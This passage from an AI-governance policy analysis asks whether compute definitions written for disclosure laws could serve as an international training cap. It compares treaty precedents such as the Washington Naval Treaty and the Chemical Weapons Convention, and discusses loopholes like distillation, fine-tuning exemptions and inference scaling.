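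Slower updates matter less in most treaties because less depends on their lists. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the parties to the chemical weapons treaty added this family of chemicals to the list that determines what states must declare and open to inspection. The change took effect in June 2020. But using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, whether or not it is listed. A training cap has only a weak equivalent of this general ban. The MIRI draft also bans efforts to build superintelligence, but it would be hard to prove that an approved run below the cap was part of such an effort.

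A treaty could also let countries opt out of changes. Under the whaling convention of 1946, three-quarters of the members voting can change the catch limits, but a government that objects within ninety days is not bound. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling adopted in 1982, and has hunted whales commercially under its objection since 1993. Opt-outs keep reluctant countries inside a treaty, but they would defeat the purpose of a cap, because the country that opted out of a reduction would most likely be the one that intended to train above the new limit.

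### Agreeing to reductions in advance

Governments have good reasons to resist changes they did not ratify. In the United States, the Senate consents to a particular text, and an international body that could rewrite that text would take over some of the Senate's work. In a 2006 case about pesticide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol, an American appeals court held that decisions the parties made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. Part of its reasoning was that treating them as law would raise constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body.

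Legislators can avoid this difficulty by agreeing in advance to a limited kind of change. Congress had already done so for phase-out schedules. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule if the parties speed up the Protocol's. EU law similarly lets the Commission amend the non-essential parts of a law, within a power that the legislature has defined and can take back.

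A treaty could apply the same principle by setting a range. The technical body might be allowed to move the cap anywhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while any change outside that range would need ratification. This would satisfy many constitutional objections, but it would keep the veto, which favors anyone who prefers delay.

A better design would include the reductions in the treaty itself. The cap could fall each year to a third of its previous level unless the Executive Council unanimously agreed to suspend the reduction. A single member could then veto a suspension but not a reduction. States would ratify the schedule with the rest of the treaty, so none could complain of being bound without consent. The Montreal Protocol also began with scheduled cuts, and governments used adjustments mainly to bring them forward.

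But the schedule might be wrong. If research restrictions stopped algorithmic progress, a falling cap would take away useful models for no gain in safety. The technical body could publish a yearly estimate of progress to help the council decide whether to suspend a reduction, but historical estimates range widely, and the body's estimate would miss secret research. The council would also need to know what it was trying to hold steady. MIRI distinguishes between keeping new models less capable than the best ones from before the agreement, which inspectors could roughly test, and keeping them below the level at which AI becomes unacceptably dangerous, which nobody knows. The first aim forbids more, but the council can measure whether it is being met.

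Scheduled reductions also could not continue indefinitely. Cutting the cap to a third of its level each year would bring it to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring can perform that much computation in about a week. The MIRI draft's limits on post-training and unapproved runs would have to fall as well, so ever smaller clusters would need inspection. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Reductions could compensate for a few years of better algorithms, but over decades the treaty would depend on slowing algorithmic research.

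### Settling unclear words

A government can also change a limit by announcing a new reading of it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration declared that the treaty allowed the development and testing of space-based defences using new technologies such as lasers. The Soviet Union rejected this reading, as did American senators who said it contradicted what the Senate had heard before approving the treaty. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. A government under a training cap could similarly announce that a "training run" means one uninterrupted process, so that its laboratories no longer had to add together the compute used in successive runs.

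International law lets parties settle such questions by agreeing later on what their treaty means, but rivals may take years to agree, and a developer needs an answer before it starts training. The technical body could answer written questions within a fixed time, such as thirty days, and publish the answers with the developer's secrets removed. Each answer would bind inspectors everywhere until the Executive Council replaced it. While a question was pending, the stricter reading would apply, so a developer unsure whether to count the 2 × 10^23 FLOP it used to generate synthetic data would have to count it or wait.

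## Why may a definition written for disclosure fail as a ban?

Quick answers to developers' questions would clarify a treaty's wording, but wording borrowed from a disclosure law might still fail in a ban. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Mistakes cost more under a ban than under a duty to report.
2. Developers put up with a duty but will redesign their training to escape a prohibition.
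3. A company and a regulator can settle the meaning of vague words by talking, but criminal courts demand clarity and rival governments read vague words in their own favour.
4. A regulator can work with a developer's own estimates, but a distrustful foreign government cannot.

All four are broadly true. The second is the most serious, because a loophole can distort a compute count far more than an honest mistake can.

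### What a mistake costs

A threshold can go wrong by catching a harmless model or by missing a dangerous one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) explains why the first mistake matters little in a disclosure law. The paper separates process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do. In the food industry, nutrition labels are a process rule and ingredient bans are a substantive one. If a registration duty catches the wrong company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, which the paper calls "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. Poor understanding of those risks is a reason to adopt process rules early, because they produce information, but it can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one.

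The table below gives invented costs for both mistakes, assuming that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing one. A cap would have prevented the model altogether, while a report would have helped officials remove a hundredth of the risk.

| Mistake | Disclosure trigger | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a harmless model | $1 million in paperwork | $500 million for a lost project |
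| Missing a dangerous model | $100 million, the value of the missing report | $10 billion, the value of preventing the model |

Suppose a badly worded definition catches twenty harmless models and misses one dangerous one. These mistakes would cost $120 million under a disclosure trigger and $20 billion under a cap, more than 160 times as much. A cap's correct decisions are also worth more, so this does not make it a bad idea, but its drafters should be willing to put much more effort into the wording.

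The same figures show why people disagree about which mistake to risk. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected cost of missing a dangerous model is twenty times the cost of losing a harmless one, so the cap should be low. At 0.01%, the expected cost falls to $100 million, a fifth of the cost of losing a harmless model, and the cap should be higher. Heim and Koessler advise that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds so that they affect fewer developers. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and want the strictest requirement to apply at a very low threshold.

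Better risk calculations will not settle this question soon. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would like similar limits for AI, but they warn that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

Mistakes are also easier to correct under a disclosure law. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, as posing systemic risk, although it was trained with only 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. If the paper is right, a risky model fell below the threshold, but the Commission can still impose the safety duties. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can use the rebuttal procedure.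 Under a cap, officials who discover that a lawful run has produced a dangerous model can order its owner to stop using it, but they cannot be sure of recovering every copy.

### Where developers would put their effort

A company that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in California could probably count 10% less and avoid filing a report. But its engineers' time would cost more than the report, so it has little reason to try. Under a cap, the same reduction would decide whether the company could train the model at all. Developers would look for the exclusion that gave them the most capability for the least effort, including ones that drafters had added for good reasons.

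Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, applies Goodhart's law to compute thresholds. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. One of Hooker's examples comes from Executive Order 14110, which set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could keep such data just below half of the total and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, even though the model might still learn a great deal of biology.

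Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for gaps of this kind in the executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047. They identify four ways to get more capability out of each counted operation:

- A developer can fine-tune an existing model extensively.
- It can reuse an old model to teach a new one.
- It can expand a trained model by adding untrained parts and training those.
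- It can spend more computation each time somebody uses the finished model.

SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over the threshold. None of the three texts adjusted for the computation saved by reusing or expanding an existing model when both the original and the new model stayed below the threshold, and none counted the computation used to run a model.

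Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and that expansion saves between 20% and 76%. They propose adjusting the thresholds accordingly, for example by lowering the European one to 10^24 FLOP for a model that learned from another.

One proposal would count fine-tuning compute only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. To reduce the error by 2%, roughly the smallest change clearly distinguishable from noise, a developer has to multiply compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. Fine-tuning below the 15% threshold is therefore unlikely to produce a measurable general improvement. The threshold would work well in a disclosure law because it would exempt thousands of small modifications from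 reporting. Under a cap, every developer at the limit would use the exemption to add just under 15% more compute.

The correction for expansion would be harder to agree on. If expansion saves 20% of training compute, a cap of 10^24 FLOP should fall to 8 × 10^23 for expanded models. If it saves 76%, the cap should fall to 2.4 × 10^23. A regulator can choose a round number in between, as Pistillo and Villalobos do. Governments negotiating a ban would each prefer the number that suited their own laboratories, and they would have to revisit it as new techniques appeared. Erben and colleagues expect this problem even in the EU, warning that each definition rewards designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose.

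A cap that covers unreleased models does close one of the gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses it to produce a smaller model for sale. The cap would forbid training the teacher, so developers would have to rely on large models from before the treaty.

A cap gives developers a stronger reason than a disclosure rule does to exploit another gap by shifting computation from training to use. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would do this merely to avoid regulation, because every answer would then cost more. Their argument is persuasive when the regulation only requires disclosure, but a developer under a cap has no lawful way to train the larger model, so it would be more willing to pay for expensive answers.

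### Vague words and unchecked figures

California's phrase "material modifications" causes few problems today because a company in doubt can file a report anyway. In the EU, a provider can discuss its case with officials who prefer dialogue to formal proceedings. Under a ban, the safe choice for a developer in doubt is to give up the training run, which is a greater burden than filing a report or talking to officials.

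Governments would probably enforce a cap with criminal penalties, and criminal law demands clearer wording than disclosure rules do. An Oklahoma law made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". In 1926 the US Supreme Court held this too vague to enforce, because contractors could not tell what rate or area the legislature meant. European human-rights law likewise requires that people be able to foresee what will count as a crime. Even when a vague criminal law survives, American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If it was unclear whether a cap covered some kind of training, a court might well exclude it, making the cap looser than its drafters intended.

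Unless governments agree to accept a court's decision, each decides for itself what the words of a definition mean. Each must also decide whether to believe the other side's figures. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU ask providers for two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. They treat only an implausible gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of a violation, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They concede that this method cannot detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both estimates and can make the results agree.

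The EU can tolerate that weakness because a provider gains little by lying and risks a large fine. Under an international cap, a government cannot fine a rival state, which may have falsified the figures itself.

### What the Washington Naval Treaty left out

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy by weight. A ship's weight depends on what it is carrying, so the negotiators defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. The exclusion was reasonable because Britain and the United States needed ships that could cross oceans, and counting the fuel would have forced them to give up guns or armour for range.

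Naval designers soon saw how the definition could help them. American battleships carried fuel oil in tanks along their sides, where it also helped absorb torpedo blasts. This design predated the treaty, but because the definition excluded fuel, this part of a ship's protection did not count toward its tonnage. The treaty also let navies add 3,000 tons to existing battleships for defence against aircraft and submarines. The United States applied that allowance to two aircraft carriers it was building, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, each of which came to about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000.

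Japan used a gap in another of the treaty's definitions, which counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons. Smaller carriers did not use up a navy's quota, so Japan began building one, the *Ryūjō*, before the powers closed the gap in 1930. The treaty's limit on cruisers, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, also became a target. Few earlier cruisers had been so large, but all five navies were soon building them to that size.

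The signatories also disagreed about the treaty's wording. It forbade changes to the "general type of mounting" of a battleship's main guns. When the US Navy wanted to alter the mountings so its guns could point higher and fire further, Britain objected that this would break the treaty. The American government disagreed, and the navy later modified several ships.

The treaty required each navy to tell the others how much a new ship weighed, but gave nobody the right to check. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were officially within the 10,000-ton limit but weighed more than 11,000 tons. Britain found this out by luck in 1936, when one of them, the *Gorizia*, needed repairs in the dry dock at Gibraltar.

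Incentives, vague wording and self-reporting therefore all caused the predicted trouble. Yet the treaty achieved its main purpose for more than a decade. Apart from two British ships, Britain, the United States and Japan started no new battleships until the limits expired at the end of 1936. The limits expired because Japan had withdrawn over the size of its quota, and the loopholes played little part.

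The naval treaty could survive its loopholes partly because they were small. Three thousand extra tons added 9% to a 33,000-ton carrier, and the Italian cruisers were less than 20% overweight. A heavier ship is usually better, but reclassifying its fuel could not make it ten times better. A developer who reuses an existing model may get the result of training with ten times the compute, so a training cap would need a tighter definition than the naval treaty had.

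### A ban that does not depend on the number

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids this difficulty because its ban depends mainly on purpose, as the Novichok case showed. It allows toxic chemicals and their ingredients for purposes such as industry or medicine, in types and amounts that fit those purposes. Most of the quantities it sets only trigger declarations and inspections. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both inks and mustard gas. A state must declare any plant that produces, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it in a year, and above ten tonnes the plant is subject to routine inspection.

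Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that kept each of its plants just below a one-tonne reporting threshold would avoid some paperwork but gain no right to make mustard gas. The thresholds can therefore be rough, much like those in AI disclosure laws. The convention does set a firm limit on how much a state may hold of the chemicals the convention lists as most dangerous. The limit is one tonne in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons.

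An AI treaty could copy this design by banning attempts to build superintelligence and using compute only to decide which training runs developers must declare. Developers would have less reason to lower their compute totals, because staying under the threshold would not make a forbidden project lawful. However, a purpose test is easier to apply to chemicals than to AI, because inspectors can compare a plant's stock of thiodiglycol with its output of ink. A laboratory building a better programming assistant and one trying to automate AI research may use the same chips, data and methods, and both want a more capable model.

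The MIRI draft agreement includes a ban based on purpose, but it presumes the forbidden purpose from unauthorised compute, so most cases would still depend on the compute count. A separate purpose clause could help against a developer whose records showed that it had arranged its training to avoid the cap, but it could not replace a number that inspectors can measure.

### Whether compute tracks danger

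Even a perfect count of compute would be a poor basis for a ban if compute had little to do with danger. Heim and Koessler start from the scaling laws, which link more compute to lower prediction error. They add that lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

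They conclude that the cruder the proxy, the cheaper and easier to reverse the requirements based on it should be. Officials might impose some precautions on the basis of compute alone, but should be able to lift them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues similarly rely on tests of a model's abilities to decide what safety measures a company needs. These defences of compute thresholds do not apply directly to a cap, because a cap uses compute alone to decide whether a training run is allowed.

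Hooker doubts that compute works well even as a filter, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones. Many of these comparisons are based on the number of weights, though, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough data.

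At least one of Hooker's examples holds up when checked. Falcon 180B has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI cap would have forbidden Falcon 180B but allowed Llama 3 8B, which Hooker says easily outperforms it.

Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds against Hooker, but their answers depend on the European setting and do not work for a cap. They note that the Commission can still designate a small model if it turns out to be dangerous. They would also use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, which does not require a fixed relationship between compute and ability. Hooker's own remedy, a threshold that moves with the distribution of each year's models, would not suit a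 cap either, because it would rise with the frontier.

#### Reinforcement learning

Erben and colleagues say that compute thresholds would fail even in a disclosure law if developers stopped training larger base models and instead greatly improved old ones with post-training that used little compute. Models would become more capable while their total training compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, though they reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

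Post-training has become more important, but it also uses more compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and recommended leaving it out of the count. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. In 2026 Cursor's later training accounted for most of the compute behind its Composer models. A definition that counts reinforcement learning will include this growth, but the scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pre-training, so nobody can assume that an operation of reinforcement learning adds the same amount of ability as an operation of pre-training.

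The effect of post-training also matters. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do from training that extends what it can do. The paper argues that the name of a method does not show which has happened, so reinforcement learning might do either. If post-training mostly improves reliability, the base model roughly limits what the final model can do, and limiting pre-training is a sensible way to limit ability. If post-training often extends what the model can do, a cap needs a strict limit on it as well. The paper proposes this distinction but does not measure how often each happens in frontier models.

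#### Computation at the time of use

Computation at the time of use, or inference, is a bigger problem because training totals leave it out entirely. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the effect:

E = T × M^0.7

- T is the model's training compute.
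- M is the factor by which a user increases the computation for each task.
- E is the training compute a model would have needed to perform as well without the extra computation.

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation at inference, E is about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. A model trained with as much compute as the MIRI cap allows would then perform like one trained with several times the American disclosure threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a similar example, in which repeated attempts and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. It also surveys existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

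These figures are rough, and Ord stresses their limits. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, although OpenAI has shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are greatest where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Supporters of a cap still have reason to worry, because programming is central to automating AI research.

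Adding inference to the total would create a different problem. Ord points out that thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones, but a total that included inference would depend on how people used the model. The same weights could be lawful for one customer and unlawful for another who ran them longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways a model can become more dangerous or capable without a matching rise in counted compute. Better accounting of training compute could address distillation and fine-tuning, but not inference.

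### When a rough definition may be good enough

Supporters of a cap do not deny most of this. MIRI cites both Hooker and Pistillo and Villalobos. It replies that the definition does not have to work alone, because a low limit, research restrictions and chip monitoring would each make the errors smaller or less dangerous.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that one large loophole would not let anyone pass the frontier. A loophole worth a factor of ten would allow the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run, a size several companies had already exceeded before MIRI published its draft. Several loopholes at once might let a developer pass the frontier, especially if inference is among them. MIRI calls the number a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little to train superintelligence.

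The research restrictions address Hooker's complaint that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. If a monitored run may use only approved methods, a new technique is forbidden until the technical body approves it, even if the counting rules don't cover it. This is the best protection against unforeseen loopholes, but it is harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a better algorithm may fit on a few pages. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

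Chip monitoring gives inspectors better evidence than a rival's own estimates. It could also limit inference, the computation done when a model is used, because heavy inference needs many chips. Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a model. But the MIRI draft sets no limit on computation per task.

Other proposals limit the speed of computation as well as the total. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. Of those four, Miotti's forbids processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre's forbids speeds above 10^20, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 10^15 each. A speed limit applies whether the chips are training a model or running one. However, both proposals combine it with a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, which leaves much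 less room for loopholes. Developers can also spread inference across several sites more easily than training, so inspectors would have to add up the speeds of sites working on the same task.

MIRI's reply is convincing if the cap, monitoring and research restrictions are adopted together. A definition borrowed from a disclosure law, with its worst exclusions removed, might then work well enough, because inspectors would watch the chips and developers could not introduce new methods. In negotiations, however, governments could accept a numerical limit fairly easily, while monitoring would expose their data centres and research restrictions would reach into universities and private laboratories. If they adopted the limit and weakened the other measures, the cap would depend almost entirely on its definition.
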